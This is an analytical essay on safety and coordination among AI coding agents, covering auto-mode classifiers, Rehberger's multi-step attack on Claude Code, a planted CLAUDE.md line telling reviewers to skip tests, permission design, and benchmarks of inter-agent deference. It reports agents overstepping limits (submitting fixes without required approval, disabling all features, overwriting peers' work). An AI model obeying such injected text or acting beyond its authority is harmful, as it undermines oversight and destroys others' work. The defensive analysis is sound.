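Claude Code used to ask its user to approve many actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its plans. In this mode, a classifier instead checks whether each action is safe or risky. The harness also scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the coding model if it finds any.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, without showing them to Anthropic beforehand. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

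| Models | With automatic checks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models | 0% | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost everything even without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds. It also had only 72 different scenarios, and ten runs of one scenario aren't ten separate attacks. If each scenario counts once, zero successes in 72 is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 4%, at 95% confidence.

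Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Opus 5 to run his code in auto mode. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three versions of his attack five times each, with success rates between 60% and 80%. The attack began with a request to summarise a web page and continued through steps that each looked harmless. It relied on Claude refusing to run a suspicious program, because Claude's own replacement for that program then ran the malicious code.

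Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic had also warned in its announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and reported a 7% miss rate on a separate set of artificial attacks.

The two results measure different things. Trajectory Labs measured how many attacks from a fixed set worked, and had developed that set against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Rehberger designed his attack for the system he was testing, then measured how reliably it worked. His 60% to 80% excludes any ideas he tried and abandoned, so it isn't the share of all attacks that would succeed. But an attacker needs only one reliable method, and a fixed test may not include it.

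Rehberger's attack may not count as prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts a reader's objection that Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Instead, the surrounding files caused Claude's own code to do something unintended. A model that ignored every injected instruction could still make this mistake.

### What the agent should do

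Suppose Maria's agent is reviewing Tom's branch and finds a new instruction in CLAUDE.md for reviewers to approve the branch without running the tests. Under the usual order of authority, an instruction in an unreviewed branch can't override Maria's request for a review. Her agent should run the tests anyway and treat the instruction as information about the branch.

The agent should also tell Maria about the instruction, even if the tests pass. A useful report would be "Tom's branch adds a line to CLAUDE.md that tells reviewers to skip the tests. I ignored it and ran them. I don't know who wrote it." Giving the file and line number is better than pasting the text into a comment, where the next agent would read it too.

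The agent shouldn't assume that Tom's agent is hostile. Tom's agent might have copied the line from an issue or added it to save time, or an attacker might have used Tom's credentials. Cline's issue-sorting agent probably helped an attacker without any bad purpose of its own, and the unauthorised release came from the project's own publishing account.

Reverting all of Tom's commits or ignoring every later message from his agent would therefore punish the wrong party and might destroy good work. Maria's agent can reasonably check the rest of that branch more closely, because an agent that followed one injected instruction may have followed others. Tom also needs to know, since he can stop his agent and replace any credentials it could use.

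An agent's suspicion can also be mistaken. In SWE-Touch, Claude Opus 4.8 took its own user for an attacker. An agent that ignores a suspicious message still has to find out what changed.

If an agent discovers that it has been misled, it should stop and tell its principal what it ran and which credentials were accessible. It may not be able to repair the damage itself. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command.

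### Limits on permissions

Permissions determine how much harm a misled agent can do. An attacker who fails against the model can try again, and an attack like Rehberger's may not require the model to obey anything. Datadog's exploited job had no model, and the limits on it still protected the main branch.

Asking a person to approve each action is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and showed each one a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. But their rejection rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people stop reading prompts when they see too many.

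Security engineers call the alternative least privilege: giving a program only the access its task requires. Hamsen and colleagues provide an example of an agent that labels pull requests by their titles:

1. An ordinary script saves the title to a file.
2. The agent reads that file and writes a category to another. It can't use any other files or run commands.
3. A second script checks that the category is one of three permitted words.
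4. Only then does a step with the necessary credential add the label.

Even if an injected title completely controlled the model, the worst result would be a wrong label. The third step matters because the agent's output can carry an attack to the next program, which shouldn't trust that output either.

The same approach would have helped Cline. An agent that sorts issues from the public has to read strangers' text, but it doesn't need to run arbitrary commands. Khan recommended removing that ability, keeping caches out of jobs that hold publishing credentials, and using separate credentials for nightly and final releases. A reviewer like ambient-code's could take its CLAUDE.md from the main branch, so a pull request couldn't change the instructions for its own review.

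Willison agrees with Rehberger that agents running on a developer's computer should be sandboxed if they are at risk of attack, with restricted network access and no access to the user's home directory or cloud credentials. OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex with no internet access during tasks, but users wanted agents to be able to install missing libraries, so OpenAI now lets them choose which sites an agent can reach for each project. Maria could allow only the registry her program needs. Her agent might still download a malicious library from it, but the library would have a harder time sending her code or credentials anywhere else.

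## Rules for deferring to another agent's work

Permissions can keep a misled agent away from the main branch, but Maria's agent needs permission to edit the same file as Tom's agent. Whether it keeps Tom's line depends on a deference norm, a rule for when an agent should keep, adapt to, question or replace a peer's work. OpenAI, Anthropic and individual developers have written such rules into their agents' instructions.

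### How OpenAI changed the rule for Codex

In a forum thread, *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user complained that Codex reverted files to the last commit as "clean up" if anyone changed them while it was working. Codex's prompt has forbidden this since at least October 2025, when it instructed the model to stop and ask about unexpected changes.

In the version of the prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also tells the model to ignore changes in unrelated files and to work with changes in files it has recently edited. If Tom's agent edits an unrelated file while Maria's agent is working, Maria's agent has conflicting instructions to ignore the change and to stop immediately. OpenAI also tells the model not to end with a question unless it is truly blocked.

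OpenAI later relaxed the rule about stopping. *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, an online comparison from June 2026 or earlier, shows two later versions:

| Codex prompt | An unrelated change appears | A change that affects the task appears |
|---|---|---|
| For GPT-5.3-Codex | Stop and ask | Stop and ask |
| Later version | Carry on | Stop and ask if it directly conflicts with the task |
| Newer version | Ignore it | Work with it, and ask only if the task has become impossible |

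All three still forbid reverting the change. The newest rule works well for the sorting line, because Maria's agent would add `key=str.lower` to Tom's version and ask only if the two requests couldn't both be met. But the prompt still tells the model to assume that unfamiliar changes came from the user or generated output, and doesn't mention other people's agents.

Not every Codex user has the newest rule. Tech Dev Notes shows an older prompt in the files of an August 2026 Codex release, so the rule may depend on which model Maria selects.

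OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* goes further, offering developers sample prompts that let the model create worktrees and resolve merge conflicts without asking. The model should stop before destructive or irreversible actions, when the scope changes significantly, when it is blocked, or when the user has to make a decision.

A change to Codex titled *clarify that gpt-5-codex should not amend commits unless requested* also added a ban on amending. Amending replaces the latest commit with a new version, and in a shared directory that commit may be Tom's.

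A rule can also be safe in one setting and harmful in another. *System Prompt of Codex*, a repost of a prompt for Codex agents in containers, requires the agent to leave its worktree clean, with nothing uncommitted. This is harmless in a private container, but in the directory that Maria and Tom share, Maria's agent could comply only by committing or removing Tom's unfinished work.

### Claude Code's equivalent

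Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, as Willison notes, so the public knows its rules mainly from copies users have extracted. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), the September 2025 version banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them, and required Claude to check who wrote a commit before amending it. That check would protect a commit under Tom's name, but not one that another of Maria's agents had made under hers.

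A longer passage copied in *Executing Actions with Care* tells Claude to consider how easily someone could undo an action and how many people it would affect. Claude may edit files and run tests freely but should ask before overwriting uncommitted changes. If it finds unfamiliar files or branches, it should investigate before deleting them, because they may be "the user's in-progress work". It should usually resolve merge conflicts instead of discarding one side's changes.

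Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives developers a shorter version of this passage, which tells Claude not to discard unfamiliar files that "may be in-progress work". The shorter wording fits a shared codebase better because it doesn't imply that the work is the user's.

In July 2026 Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that strict rules had once prevented disasters such as deleted files, but newer models could rely more on judgement. The company measured no loss on its coding evaluations, but these usually give one agent a repository to itself, so they might not show that a model had become more careless with another agent's work.

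### Steinberger's rules

In *Agent rules for git* (steipete, 2025), the developer Peter Steinberger gives his agents rules that explicitly mention other agents. An agent may delete files that its own changes have made obsolete, but it may revert only its own work unless told otherwise. It must list each file by name when it commits, and it needs a written instruction before running a destructive git command.

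His most specific rule is that an agent must stop and ask the user before deleting a file to fix an error in an automated check, since another agent may be halfway through editing nearby code. Suppose Tom's agent has created `export.py` but hasn't yet written a function that the file uses. The check fails, and Maria's agent could make it pass by deleting the file, but the error would go away anyway when Tom's agent finished the function half an hour later.

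Steinberger also tells agents to coordinate before removing each other's edits, but this rule is harder to follow. When a reader asked how the agents should coordinate, Steinberger replied, "just pick different tasks". Another reader asked Codex which other agents were running, and it answered that it could see only its own session. Agents therefore need a shared list or a message channel to follow a rule to coordinate.

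Any of these rules can fail if the agent doesn't notice the peer's work. Vaughan (2026) notes that agents often don't reread files that have changed, and that a recent version of Codex CLI didn't notify the model of outside changes during a session. His suggested AGENTS.md rule tells the agent to reread every file just before editing it, and to stop and show the user the difference if the file has changed. He also provides a script that compares each file with the version the agent last read and blocks the edit if they differ. The script is more dependable than the rule because it doesn't rely on the model to do the check.

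### Five possible norms

An agent that notices an unfamiliar change could stop and ask, work around it, adapt to whatever came first, let the code's owner decide, or judge both versions and keep the better one.

Stopping to ask makes sense because Maria's agent can't see Tom's request and asking can't delete anything. But Maria may be away, or may not recognise the line either. Her agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends first finishing everything that doesn't depend on the answer, and OpenAI describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask a question and keep working.

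Working around a change takes up nobody's time and is clearly right when the files are unrelated. Within one function, it tends to produce duplicate code. Maria's agent could leave Tom's sorting alone and write a second sorting function for her screen, but anyone who later fixed a sorting bug would have to find both. A single workaround may still be worth it, because merging two functions is easier than recovering a lost one, but if every agent did this, the codebase would soon be hard to maintain.

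It makes sense for the later agent to adapt to the earlier agent's work, because it can read the existing code, while the earlier agent couldn't have planned for code that didn't exist yet. ParallACT's hand-offs support this norm, since the second agent often satisfied both requests. But the earlier edit isn't necessarily correct, and a hasty change could constrain a careful one. The norm works best as a rule about how to write the code, so Tom's agent can build on Maria's line without accepting that her request takes priority over his.

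An owner can settle a dispute that the agents can't. The owner might be a maintainer responsible for the file or, for routine choices, an agent that has claimed the function. In ParallACT, naming an owner was associated with fewer merge conflicts. Many files have no clear owner, though, and a maintainer who had to approve every overlapping edit would delay everyone. A team can avoid most of that delay by sending the owner only the disputes that have no joint solution.

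The case for judging code on its merits is that the program's users gain nothing from a rule that protects bad code because of who wrote it. If a test shows that a peer's function returns the wrong customer, an agent has a good reason to replace the function. But Maria's agent will probably judge Tom's line by Maria's request and find it wrong, while Tom's agent judges her line by his request and finds it wrong too. A fairer version of the norm would require any replacement to pass both agents' tests. Maria's agent would then have to preserve what Tom wanted, so it would mostly be adapting to his work.

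### What a mistake would cost

An agent can choose between these norms partly by comparing the cost of a question with the cost of a mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance that replacing some unfamiliar lines would destroy work that somebody wanted. If the lines are uncommitted and took four hours to write, the average loss is

0.05 × 240 minutes = 12 minutes.

A question that takes up five minutes of Maria's time is cheaper, so her agent should ask. If Tom had committed the lines and someone could restore them from git in ten minutes, the average loss would be

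0.05 × 10 minutes = 0.5 minutes.

The question would then take ten times as long as the expected loss of time. In general, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *q*, where *p* is the chance of destroying wanted work, *L* is the time needed to replace it and *q* is the time the question takes. With a five-minute question, the agent should ask about the uncommitted lines if *p* is above about 2%, but about the committed ones only if it is above 50%. A rough estimate of *p* is therefore enough, and the agent would struggle to make a precise one.

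The calculation is correct only if asking always prevents the mistake. If Maria's answers prevented only half of such mistakes, asking about the uncommitted lines would save six minutes on average, barely more than the time it takes. The ten-minute figure also depends on Tom noticing the loss quickly. If his export sends a wrongly sorted list to another company every night for a week, restoring the code won't correct the lists already sent.

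Maria spends five minutes on the question, while Tom loses the four hours. An agent that counted only its own principal's time would have no reason to ask, so the agent has to count everyone's time.

Agents can often limit the damage from mistakes in advance. For agents working in the same directory, Software Mansion's *Going 10x* recommends small, frequent commits that contain only the agent's own changes. If Tom's agent commits every 15 minutes, an overwrite can destroy at most 15 minutes of its work, and the average loss falls from 12 minutes to 45 seconds or less. Maria's agent can also copy the file to a safe place before editing it.

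Anthropic says Claude Code similarly takes a snapshot of the affected files before changing them, so that the user can undo the changes. If Tom's agent has since edited one of those files, restoring the whole snapshot could erase the agent's edits.

Some users object to giving reversibility so much weight. Anthropic suggests a prompt that tells Claude to proceed without asking when an action is reversible and follows from the original request. Milco found this passage in Claude Code and, in *Proceed Without Asking*, blamed it for work he had never approved. The passage also tells Claude that the user isn't watching, which was untrue in his case. He included the line "Reversibility confers no mandate" in the instructions he wrote to override it.

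That principle is sound. Being able to undo an edit easily doesn't give an agent the authority to make it. Maria's request allows her agent to change how the program treats capital letters, but not to remove Tom's option, even if git could restore it in seconds. Milco also wants the agent to ask him about every technical decision that has more than one defensible answer. That could work for someone who watches the session closely, but it would produce a lot of questions for anyone else.

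### Four cases

No norm works well everywhere:

| Norm | Uncommitted edits in the same function | Merged commit breaks the build | Peer's code has a security flaw | Two agents revert each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | Safe, but the user may not know the answer | Everyone waits | Works if the answer comes before release | Ends the loop |
| Work around it | Creates duplicate code | Build stays broken | Flaw stays | Ends the loop, but may leave duplicates |
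| Adapt to what came first | Often satisfies both requests | Spreads the fault | Builds on the flaw | Fails if both agents think they were first |
| Let the owner decide | Slow for small edits | Works if the owner is available | Works if the owner responds quickly | Settles the dispute |
| Judge on the merits | May destroy wanted work | Works, because git keeps the commit | May break the peer's feature | Can continue the loop |

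Suppose Maria's agent returns to the sorting function and finds Tom's uncommitted line, `sorted(names, reverse=descending)`. It should save a copy of the file, add `key=str.lower` to the line, check that both the sorting and the new setting work, and then tell Maria that the line includes somebody else's option. If the function keeps changing while it works, Tom's agent probably hasn't finished, and Maria's agent would do better to move to its own worktree. If the two requests are incompatible, it should leave Tom's line in place and ask.

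An agent should defer less to a merged commit that breaks the build. Suppose Tom's agent forgot to include a file in its commit, so nobody can run the program. If ten people wait half an hour for Tom to reply, they lose five hours between them. `git revert` makes a new commit that undoes the broken one but leaves it in the history, so Tom can restore the work once he has the missing file.

Maria's agent should first confirm that this commit caused the failure by building the versions just before and just after it. Anthropic recommends such a check before any command that changes a system, because a familiar symptom can have a different cause than usual. If the repair is obvious, such as correcting a misspelled name, the agent can propose that instead of a revert. Either way, it should open a pull request and tell Tom, unless the project has already authorised agents to merge emergency repairs.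 The pull request also satisfies Steinberger's requirement that an agent get explicit approval before removing a peer's work to fix an error.

A security flaw is harder to handle, because the agent that finds it may not know how to fix it without breaking something else. Say Tom's agent has written a page that shows a customer's address to anyone who enters the customer's number. If the page exists only on an unmerged branch, no customer is at risk yet. Maria's agent can report the flaw, recommend against merging and leave the repair to Tom's agent, which knows who should be able to see the page.

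If the page is already public, waiting could expose more customers. Anthropic suggests that Claude mention existing bugs in its summary at the end of a task and fix them only if the task requires it. That is sensible for most bugs but too slow for this one. Maria's agent should alert her at once so she can reach whoever can take the page offline. On a public project, it should use a private channel, since a comment on the pull request would also inform attackers.

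The agent also shouldn't take the page offline itself unless somebody has given it that authority. On Willison's blog, a developer describes how the model Astra made a product secure but unusable by switching off every feature, each marked to come back after the security fixes.

Two agents that keep reverting each other may both be acting in good faith. Maria's agent restores `key=str.lower` because her test fails without it, and Tom's agent restores `reverse=descending` for the same reason. Each can show that its version passes its test, so judging the versions on their merits won't end the reverts. One agent has to stop and ask why its edit keeps disappearing.

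Under the GPT-5.3-Codex prompt, the model should stop, summarise the situation and ask any questions it has if it finds itself editing the same files again without clear progress. OpenAI didn't write this rule for disputes between agents, but it would help with them. A stricter version would forbid an agent from repeating an edit until it has found out who removed the first one and why. Wikipedia similarly bars its editors, in general, from reverting a page more than three times in 24 hours. Agents need a lower limit, since they can revert each other dozens of times before anyone looks.

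### Too much deference

An agent can also defer so much that nobody's work gets done. In a deadlock, for example, Maria's agent might wait for Tom's to finish the sorting function while Tom's agent waits for a test from hers. A time limit helps because an agent that reaches it can tell its principal what it needs.

Claude Code's longer rule, as copied in *Executing Actions with Care*, covers lock files, which programs create to keep others out. Claude should find out which process holds the lock instead of deleting the file. If that process is no longer running, perhaps because the peer crashed, waiting longer doesn't protect anyone.

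Both agents may also back off. In some ParallACT runs, each agent avoided the contested code. The same could happen with the sorting line if each agent left it to the other out of courtesy, and asking them to be more considerate would make this problem worse.

A tie-breaking rule can settle which agent defers, even if the rule is arbitrary. For example, the agent whose branch name comes first in the alphabet could write the contested line. Without a shared rule, each agent could toss a coin to decide whether to continue. Half the time, exactly one would continue. Otherwise, both would continue or both would withdraw, and they would have to toss again, so they would need two rounds on average. A shared rule is faster, but both agents must know it in advance.

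Constant questions are the most common complaint about cautious agents. Suppose Maria's agent comes across 30 unfamiliar committed changes in a day. If each question takes her five minutes, asking about every change would take two and a half hours and, under the earlier assumptions, prevent an average loss of only 15 minutes. She would probably also start approving things without reading them, as Anthropic's paid testers did.

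The vendors have responded by discouraging unnecessary questions. CodeDocs Vault published another extracted Claude Code passage, which allows Claude to turn to the user only when it is stuck after investigating, "not as a first response to friction". Anthropic warns that its "proceed without asking" prompt can make a model less likely to ask about requests that really are ambiguous. A team with a shared directory should therefore add a specific exception for a peer's uncommitted work.

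Deference can also preserve bugs, like the mistaken edits that agents left in place in SWE-Touch. With several agents, one bug can spread into everyone's code. Suppose Tom's function returns the eighth customer when Maria's agent asks for the seventh. Her agent leaves his function alone and subtracts one from every number before calling it. Her code now works, but when someone fixes Tom's function, her code will return the sixth customer. Her agent should have reported the bug and proposed a fix, even if that took longer.

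### Whether the work deserves respect for its own sake

These rules could protect a peer's code because a person wanted it, or because the peer made it. The two reasons usually lead to the same behaviour, but they differ when an agent does something nobody requested. Suppose Tom's agent adds the Z-to-A option but also renames 40 variables that Tom never mentioned. If only people's wishes count, the rules give the new names no special protection, and Maria's agent can propose changing them back.

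It still shouldn't do so silently, because it can't tell from the code what Tom asked for. He may have wanted the new names or started using them since. Even in unrequested work, a strange-looking line may be there because its author found that the obvious version fails. So an agent that doesn't know why the code exists should assume it has a purpose until it learns otherwise, whichever reason for respect is correct.

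Even if an agent can have an interest in its work surviving, it is unclear how removing a line would harm one whose session has ended and that will never learn of the change. Some philosophers think that a person's wishes still matter after death, and they might say the same about an agent's wishes after its session ends. But Tom's agent wrote the line to carry out Tom's request, so respecting the agent's purpose still means considering what Tom wants.

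The difference matters for Steinberger's rule that an agent may not remove a peer's work "unless everyone agrees". He runs all the agents himself, so his approval can settle any dispute. If Maria and Tom adopted the same rule and counted their agents as part of "everyone", Tom's agent could block a change that both of them wanted. Maria's agent should need Tom's agreement, not his agent's. If Tom no longer needs the Z-to-A option, Maria's agent can remove it, but should tell Tom's agent, which might otherwise put the option back.

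## How this behaviour is tested

Published tests of how an agent treats another agent's work have used prepared edits, simulated users and live agents to play the other agent. The tests also differ in how much the tested agent knows about the other agent and in what earns a good score. In the table, STALE is the Django benchmark by Xia and colleagues, and NP-Bench is Muku's test of planning.

| Test | What plays the peer | What the tested agent knows | What earns a good score |
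|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Touch | A prepared edit, with messages from a simulated user | Its user made the edit and is sure it's right | Fixing the original bug |
| OpenAI's undo test | A simulated user's edits | It must undo only its own changes | Removing its own changes and keeping the user's |
| STALE | A script, or an agent working separately | Usually nothing, sometimes the exact change | Code that still works once both changes are in |
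| NP-Bench | A script or live agents | Nothing, a vague warning or a full plan | A clean merge that works |
| ParallACT | A live agent | Anything from nothing to the peer's full request | Passing both requests' tests |
| CooperBench | A live agent | It has a partner and can send messages | Passing both features' tests |

A prepared edit is the same for every model, which makes the models easy to compare. A live agent, unlike a prepared edit, can answer questions and change its plan, but the score then measures how the pair performed. In ParallACT and CooperBench, both agents run the same model, so a failure can't be traced to one of them. Researchers could separate the two agents' contributions by giving every tested model the same partner.

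### How to build a fair clash

If the program already ignored capital letters, Maria's agent could pass its test by doing nothing. If no code could satisfy both people, every pair of agents would fail. Mediratta and colleagues use five checks to keep such cases out of ParallACT's contradictory pairs. Each pair has a reference solution to each request and a reconciled solution to both, and the researchers run the tests on different versions of the code:

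| Version of the code | Required result | What the check rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Fails both requests' tests | A request the program already meets |
| Each reference solution alone | Passes its own tests | An impossible request, or tests that reject correct code |
| Both solutions, applied one after the other | Fails the combined tests | Requests that don't really clash |
| Both solutions, combined by git | Fails the combined tests | A clash that git can settle by itself |
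| The reconciled solution | Passes the combined tests | Requests that no code can satisfy together |

The sorting requests would pass all five checks. The original `sorted(names)` puts "Baker" before "adams" and has no Z-to-A option, so it fails both tests. Each agent's line passes the test for its own user's request. Tom's edit no longer applies once Maria's has changed the line, so git stops at the conflict. A line that combines the two edits passes every test.

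The two checks on combining the solutions cover only the reference versions. Agents may write different code that happens to combine well, which could explain some of the successes by agents that didn't know about each other.

Complementary pairs need only two checks, both using a test of whether the two changes work together. Each reference solution must fail this test on its own, because otherwise one agent could pass it without the other's work. The two solutions combined must pass it.

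Mediratta and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether two requests could plausibly come from different people, which running code can't establish. The model rejected pairs that read like halves of one job, or in which one request revealed the other. It had also written most of the pairs it was judging, but people then reviewed every pair it accepted.

In SWE-Touch, the other party's edits are deliberately wrong. The test has no solution that combines both parties' changes, and it usually rewards removing the other party's code. ParallACT rewards preserving that code's behaviour, so a model trained on only one of these tests could learn a habit that the other penalises.

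### Measuring interference

STALE's measure of interference is the number of tests that fail only when two patches are combined. Suppose the combined code fails tests 3, 7 and 9. If Maria's patch alone already failed test 3 and Tom's alone failed test 7, only test 9 counts, and the interference is 1. In general, if *F*(A) is the set of tests that fail with patch A alone, the measure is the size of

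*F*(A and B together) − (*F*(A) ∪ *F*(B)).

Reusing the exact patches prevents luck from affecting the comparison, because neither agent gets a second attempt. The number of failures depends on how someone divided up the tests, since one bug can make three of them fail. Xia and colleagues therefore also record whether any interference occurred.

Taken literally, the formula can never count a test of Tom's new feature, because that test fails on Maria's patch alone, where the feature doesn't exist yet. Even the stale price that Xia and colleagues use as their main example would score zero, because the test has to call a bulk-update function that exists in only one of the patches. Their constructed tasks must follow a looser rule, because the failures there are in newly written functions. If the strict rule was applied to the pairs from Django's history, the single case of interference in 834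 runs could be an undercount. The original human patches passed all the new tests when combined, which is somewhat reassuring.

The history pairs were also hard to find. Xia and colleagues started with 685 merged pull requests, formed 4,262 pairs that edited a common file, and could use 417 of them. They often rejected a pair because its shared starting point already contained part of a solution. On the most closely connected pairs, GPT-5.5 had no interference in 72 runs.

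The researchers added four small helper functions to Django to produce interference on purpose. While an agent wrote code that called all four, a script changed between none and four of them. When the script renamed helpers or added a required argument, the number of failures equalled the number of changed helpers in every run. Agents that saw the finished change before starting had no such failures. A short message describing the change worked almost as well, reducing average interference across all types of change from 2.50 to 0.04.

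The message helped less with Django's own helper functions. One, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The script renamed it while GPT-5.5 wrote a function that removed spaces and hyphens and then called the helper by its old name. The two changes merged cleanly, but the program crashed. Across 12 helpers, a message prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs (82%). The message worked every time the script changed what a helper returned. When the script added a required argument, the agent sometimes edited the helper itself, despite knowing exactly what the peer had done, and caused a textual conflict.

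These messages were complete, correct and about finished work. ParallACT's agents had to write their own messages while they were still working, and gained much less from them.

Rates from constructed tasks are easy to misread. Mediratta and colleagues say that STALE found interference in most tasks, which is true of its constructed tasks but not of the pairs from Django's history. ParallACT's own failure rates don't generalise to all tasks either, because only pairs that need coordination pass its checks.

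### Why passing tests is not enough

Suppose Tom's agent deletes Maria's sorting code, notices that her test now fails, and writes a replacement that passes. The final program satisfies both people, so the run gets full marks. But Maria's agent may have spent ten minutes looking for a bug in code that had been fine until Tom's agent deleted it. Maria's code may also have handled cases that no test covers. The overwritten files in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* similarly did not affect the final test result.

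Researchers can detect this only by examining the code before the work is finished. ParallACT does so for hand-offs by counting surviving lines, but it counts an improved line as lost. *AsynCodeBench* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether the code works. It divides 19 tasks among specialist agents and identifies 52 places where one agent's code depends on another's. It tests these connections each time the agents' work is combined, which can reveal that one worked, broke and later worked again.

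Tests of the whole program can also miss connections that never worked. In runs with a manager agent that could advise but not edit, the programs passed 48.0% of their tests on average, but only 18.8% of the connections worked. In 32 of 190 results, a program passed at least 80% of its tests with fewer than half its connections working, and in 26 of those none worked. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a half-finished program can earn half the test points, while a connection has to pass every check to count as working. Tasks also have fewer than three connections on average, so one fault can lower the connection score a lot.

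Scoring only how well an agent preserves its peer's work creates the opposite problem. Suppose four agents each attempt 100 tasks in files that a peer has edited:

| Agent | Peer's work intact | Own task finished | Needless question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never edits anything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrites whatever it finds | 40 | 90 | 0 |
| Asks before every edit | 98 | 88 | 90 |
| Adapts, and asks only when it must | 95 | 85 | 5 |

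Maria and Tom would want the last agent, although it doesn't have the best score in any column. Averaging the first two columns would favour the agent that asks before every edit. A report should therefore include all three numbers, along with the number of runs in which the agent both finished its task and kept the peer's work. That number could be from 80 to 85 for the last agent. OpenAI's combined measure counts these runs directly.

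To count needless questions, a test must include some tasks where the agent should ask, such as when Maria and Tom want the same list in different orders, and others where it should proceed without asking. None of the six tests in the first table measures needless questions. Tan and colleagues cite benchmarks for asking clarifying questions, but in those the user only sends messages and never edits the code. Researchers could combine these benchmarks with the tests in the table.

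*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, November 2026) has 250 tasks, each with four or five agents working for different people. One agent writes the fix, others review and approve it, and another submits it. The benchmark separately scores whether the fix works, whether the team completed every required step, and whether the team respected each person's limits.

In 150 of the tasks, a fifth agent responsible for quality, security or the release also had to sign off. With Claude Opus 5.5, that agent refused in 120 runs, and in 114 of them the team waited until it ran out of turns. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it refused in 52 runs, and in 49 of those another agent submitted the fix anyway. Both outcomes count as failures to complete the required steps, even though only the second involved ignoring a missing approval. The refusals may have been correct, because a fault in the test setup had hidden some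 of the records the fifth agent needed.

The same benchmark also shows how a test can understate coding ability. Wang and colleagues gave the agents shortened files that began with an added comment. In 225 of the 750 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the patch included lines from that comment, so it didn't fit the real project. Some of those fixes would have failed anyway, but GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate of 35.2% is probably too low.

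### Comparing the same task twice

Some tasks are much harder than others, so a fair comparison uses the same tasks in both conditions. In ParallACT, a single open-weight agent given both requests solved 72% of the older contradictory pairs on average, but only 43% of the newer ones. If researchers gave agents the edit history only on the newer pairs, the history would look harmful even if it had no effect.

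Suppose agents attempt 40 tasks without seeing the edit history and solve 24. With the history, they solve 18 of the same 40. Those totals could come from either of these results:

| Outcome | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved both times | 16 | 18 |
| Solved only without history | 8 | 6 |
| Solved only with history | 2 | 0 |
| Never solved | 14 | 16 |

Tasks with the same outcome both times don't help to decide which condition is better. If history made no difference, each of the other tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. In Result A, ten tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 with probability

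2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

In Result B, all six tosses would land the same way with probability 2 / 2⁶, or about 3%. Only Result B's probability is below the usual 5% threshold, although the totals are identical. This calculation is the exact McNemar test.

In a small benchmark, one task can change whether a result is significant. When ParallACT's Opus agents knew each other's requests, a git merge worked for six contradictory pairs where applying both sets of edits had failed, and it lost none that had worked before (p = 0.031). In one of the messaging settings, the conflict-resolving model gained five pairs over git and lost none (p = 0.062). With only 50 pairs, a result that isn't significant is weak evidence that a method doesn't help.

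Mediratta and colleagues also add up the changed pairs from all six open-weight combinations of harness and model. This makes the result look more certain than it is, because it can count the same pair of requests six times. Their count of how many combinations individually show a significant difference is safer.

SWE-Touch includes a simpler paired measure called retention, the share of tasks an agent usually solved alone that it still usually solved after the conflicting edits. Retention ranged from 60.8% for Qwen3-Coder-480B to 96.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Agents don't solve exactly the same tasks every time, and newly solved tasks don't offset lost ones in this measure, so even harmless edits would probably leave it below 100%. Running each agent alone a second time would show how much of the loss is due to chance.

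### What the tests leave out

Few tests involve more than two agents. Khatua and colleagues tried up to four in a small trial, and Muku had one agent change a data format that up to eight others used. With a plan, all the others adapted, but each wrote in its own file. SWE-Team-Bench has more principals than the other tests, but only one agent in each team can edit the code. None of these tests covers several people's agents editing the same function.

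The benchmarks also lack results for teams that mix vendors. CooperBench allows different models to work together, but Khatua and colleagues report results for one model at a time, and every team in SWE-Team-Bench uses a single model. Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, combined vendors on 116 separate programming problems. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed drafts by GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. The reviewer couldn't run tests, and there was no shared repository. But if swapping the roles can turn a gain into a loss, results from same-model pairs may be a poor guide to how Maria's Claude and Tom's Codex would work together.

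*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to mixing honest and hostile peers. Each of its 124 tasks has one version without an attacker and four with hostile material, such as a message or a database entry. One group of tasks involves a software team made up of four people's agents. The benchmark scores task success and attack success separately, so an agent that resisted attacks by refusing to cooperate would get a low task score, but so would an agent that programmed badly. Counting the honest messages an agent wrongly rejected would measure excessive distrust more directly.

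None of these tests includes a live CI pipeline. SWE-Team-Bench has an agent that records test results, but its tool logs a run without executing the project's tests. The agents therefore never have to work out whether they or a peer caused a failed build.

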